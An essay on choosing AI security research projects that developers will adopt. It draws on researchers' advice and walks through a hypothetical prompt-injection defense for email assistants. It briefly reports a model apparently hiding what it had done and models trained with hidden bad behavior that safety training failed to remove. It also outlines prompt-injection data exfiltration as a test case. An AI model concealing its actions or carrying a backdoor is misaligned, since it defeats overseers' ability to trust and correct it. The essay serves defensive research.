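Researchers have to choose a project long before they can know whether a company will use the result. Choosing well takes research taste, which *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Researchers also use the term for judgment about which methods will prove worth the work. Taste is slow to learn because it can take months or years to find out whether a choice was right.

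### How well experts can judge an idea in advance

Experts may be poor at predicting which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned research ideas about language models to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a language model had proposed the idea. The early scores were mostly weak predictors of the later ones. The average effectiveness score for the language model's ideas fell from 6.0 out of 10 to 4.1. The average for human ideas stayed at 4.8, but experts could still have misjudged many of those ideas individually.

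Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, and the final scores measured reviewers' opinions rather than use. Reviewers also disagree, which would weaken the correlation even if quality were fairly predictable.

Popularity may be easier to predict than usefulness. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citation data to judge research ideas, and its judgments generalized to papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. But researchers also cite defenses they have broken, so such a model could favor a defense that attracts attention over one that works. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that clear signals for learning or evaluating taste are generally lacking. Researchers also can't leave the choice entirely to an AI agent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 proposals and found that agents fell well short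 of human research communities, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

Most published advice on choosing projects rests on the experience of people whose projects succeeded. Others may have worked the same way and failed, but people rarely ask them for advice.

### What experienced researchers advise

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. Attacks on image classifiers had clear limits and a clear measure of success, but a jailbreak can be any text, and someone has to decide whether the model's response is harmful.

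Researchers often use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful, which can mislead anyone testing a defense. If an output filter resembles the judge model, it blocks the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. The filter then gets a nearly perfect score, even if both models miss the same harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it studies a real security weakness or aims to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, because researchers can measure progress on them. Such work may produce better knowledge without producing more usable defenses. Erase-and-check, for example, came with a proof that covers only a narrow kind of attack. Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that the field has rightly skipped such artificial problems to work on real security.

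Rando's *do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts) applies a similar standard to attacks, advising researchers not to work on new jailbreaks without a very good reason. Rando acknowledges the objection that people tend to believe their own paper is the one worth writing.

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, calls taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) recommends starting with the part of a project most likely to fail. He also writes the best possible conclusion before doing the research, and drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results. He finishes about one in five of the papers he starts.

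The adaptive evaluation is usually the part of a defense project most likely to fail, and authors can easily leave it until last. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an image classifier defense accepted at a leading security conference. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line broke the defense and reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Figures in the defense paper already showed that something was wrong.

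Carlini measures a contribution partly by how many months would have passed before someone else made it. By that measure, a university group contributes little by building a general chat filter, since companies have far more real traffic to train one on. It could do more by testing companies' filters or by protecting people whom companies neglect.

Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts more weight on speed. Perez often tries an idea for a day, writes a two-page plan and sends it to critics. The most useful criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it fully succeeded. Perez is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day or the first result is a month away, but accepts that a few ideas are worth the wait.

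One reader of the interview objected that this method reliably produces publications, but that someone else would have done almost all of the work anyway. Someone suggested in reply that the disagreement is partly about whether the field lacks ideas or people to carry them out. For jailbreak filters, careful engineering and testing seem scarcer than ideas, since researchers have published far more filters than outsiders have tested. A quick experiment could be very useful if it shows why an existing filter fails on long prompts, but it adds little if it only leads to another variant.

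Other disagreements are smaller than they look. *Practicing AI research* advises most people to spend more time choosing ideas, whereas Perez worries about newcomers who spend months reading before they try anything. The two concerns are compatible because a one-day experiment is also a way to choose an idea. Carlini recommends reading as much of the literature as possible, while Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* rates most reading as less valuable than running experiments but makes an exception for defenses against attacks, where much of the earlier work is relevant. Both researchers also keep other projects in mind. Perez finds it easier to leave a weak project when a better one is waiting, and Carlini (2024), in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, describes choosing projects from a running file of ideas.

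*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a 2026 forum post, bases its advice on a case of rapid adoption. In December 2025, researchers in a mentoring program, supervised by Owain Evans, published a technique for describing a model's activations in words. About four months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos that it had used a tool based on the technique. The tool helped testers find signs that the model was hiding what it had done, though such descriptions can be wrong. The post attributes Evans's success to finding problems that companies can't ignore and producing results that can be stated in a sentence or two with few caveats.

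This is a single success, and the tool helped with testing rather than blocking users' requests. Testing tools are easier to adopt because a false alarm only takes up an expert's time and a slow answer doesn't delay customers.

### Questions to ask before starting

The advice and the evidence on adoption suggest six questions for anyone who wants others to use their defense. No one has tested these questions as a set, and some have more support than others.

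| Question | Why it matters | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run this? | Many defenses need access that only the model's owner has | Documented cases, most of them from large companies |
| What would they have to change? | A defense may need new policies, data labels or ways of working | Detailed cases, such as CaMeL |
| What false positive rate would they accept? | Nearly all requests are harmless | Arithmetic and reports from deployed filters |
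| What result would show that it fails? | Authors can unintentionally choose tests that their defense passes | Experiments with adaptive attacks, and Carlini's experience |
| Will it survive the next model? | Results can change with the model, and probes need retraining | Experiments on a small number of models |
| What will be released, and who will maintain it? | Other people need working code after the paper is published | Studies of code reuse, but little direct evidence about defenses |

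### Applying the questions to a proposal

Consider a hypothetical university team that wants to protect email assistants from prompt injection. It plans to train an activation probe on Llama-3-8B to recognize emails that contain hidden instructions. When the probe flags an email, the assistant will abandon its task. The team hopes to catch 95 percent of injections while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless emails, and plans to test the probe on 500 harmless emails and 500 with injections.

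Most companies that sell email assistants rent their models and can't read the activations, so they couldn't run this probe. The team could instead attach the probe to a separate, small open-weight model that reads each email. Any developer could then use the defense, whatever model the assistant runs on. Running an extra model takes more compute, so the team chooses one with 1 billion parameters. If a probe on such a small model can't detect even obvious injections, the team should drop this design.

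A developer could easily insert the check between the mailbox and the assistant. Deciding what to do with a flagged email is harder, because if the assistant abandoned the task, every false alarm would leave the user's work unfinished. The team therefore has the assistant continue working but ask the user before it sends anything during that task.

This change also raises the acceptable false positive rate. If an assistant reads 100 emails a day, a rate of 1 percent means about one false alarm a day. Suppose developers tell the team their users would tolerate one unnecessary question a month, or one per 3,000 emails. Under the original plan, the false positive rate could be at most about 0.03 percent. But if only one email in ten belongs to a task in which the assistant sends something, only about a tenth of false alarms will lead to a question, and the acceptable rate rises to about 0.33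 percent.

The planned test is too small to show that the probe meets this target. Even if the probe flagged none of the 500 harmless emails, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it flagged three out of 3,000, the upper limit would be about 0.26 percent, which is low enough. To protect privacy, volunteers could run the probe on their own inboxes and report only the counts.

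Before building a polished version, the team writes down a result that would end the project. It will stop if an attacker with the probe's weights can get the assistant to send out private data, without any warning to the user, in more than half of attempts. The attacker gets the weights because the team plans to publish them. An attempt counts as successful only if the data is sent, so the team doesn't need a judge model to score it.

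In the first week, one member of the team attacks a rough prototype 20 times. If 15 attacks succeed, the true attack success rate is probably between 51 and 91 percent, which is enough to reject the defense, and the team stops. If none succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so the team continues but can't yet claim that the defense is strong.

The team also compares the probe with a simple rule that makes the assistant ask before emailing anyone outside the user's contacts. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks succeed with no defense, three succeed with the rule, and two succeed with both the rule and the probe. The probe prevents one more attack in 100 but requires running another model on every email. Unless the probe also lets the assistant ask fewer questions, the team should drop it and publish the comparison.

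Because the probe has its own model, a developer can replace the assistant's main model without retraining the probe. A new main model may be vulnerable to different injections, however, so the team sets aside one recent model and tests the defense on it only at the end. If that model resists nearly every injection without the probe, the probe mostly adds unnecessary questions. The team could then study the few attacks that still work or move on to another problem.

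Finally, the team plans to release the trained weights, the training code and a package that lists the exact software versions it needs. One member agrees to maintain the package for two years as part of their paid work. If nobody could commit to that, the team could still publish the work as an experiment, but it shouldn't advertise it as a tool developers can depend on.

### The case against judging research by adoption

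These questions would have ruled out some valuable research. Linear probes began as a way to study models, about ten years before Google put them into Gemini. A requirement to name a likely user might have discouraged the original work.

Reviewers can also reject an idea because the problem hasn't arrived yet. Carlini wrote a paper on how attackers could corrupt a model that learns mostly from unlabeled data. Security conferences rejected it several times because reviewers didn't think this kind of learning worked well enough to be worth attacking. After opinion changed, USENIX Security accepted the paper and gave it an award.

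People can defend any unused method by saying that it will become useful later, so this argument needs some limit. Carlini specifically predicted that developers would soon train models on huge unlabeled datasets. A defense paper could likewise name the change that would make its method useful, such as cheaper computing or access to a rented model's activations, so that readers could check whether it happened.

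Measuring research by adoption also overlooks the value of negative results. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* counts every experiment that teaches something as a win, whether or not the method works. If five teams would each spend three months on the same failing defense, a clear report from the first could save the others a combined year of work. A company that avoids a weak filter because of a published attack also benefits without adopting anything. Most of Carlini's projects end early, so a lot of this knowledge could be lost. Carlini suggests turning abandoned work into a blog post or workshop paper.

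Companies' priorities can differ from the public's. Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape what leading AI companies study. They found that research on ethics and bias now comes only from academics. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, so academics neglect these areas too. A defense that makes a chatbot less manipulative might protect users while reducing the time they spend on the service. Even if no company adopted it, a regulator could use it to test products or to show that a safer design is possible.

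*manifesto for doing good science in ai* distinguishes a scientist's job, which is to make precise claims and provide evidence for them, from an engineer's, which is to ship something that works. A paper that explains why models confuse data with instructions could improve many later defenses without containing a usable one. In *Research philosophy*, a machine learning researcher values work that others build on above citations and awards. That measure is broader than use in products, but it can mislead. Carlini warns that whole fields sometimes follow an influential paper that got something important wrong.

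Preparing for future models may be the strongest reason not to require immediate adoption. Perez describes a project in which researchers trained models to have hidden bad behavior and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove it. No product needed a fix for those models, but the result gave developers a reason not to rely on that training. Perez adds that quick experiments give little guidance in such work, because the hardest part is deciding what is worth demonstrating.

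Researchers who wait until a problem appears in a product may start working on a defense too late. Anthropic could look for signs of a cover-up in Mythos partly because others had already developed a way to put a model's activations into words. A defense for future models can't yet have a proven user or a measured false positive rate on real traffic. Researchers can still say which result would show that it fails, and release enough for others to test it when a suitable model appears.
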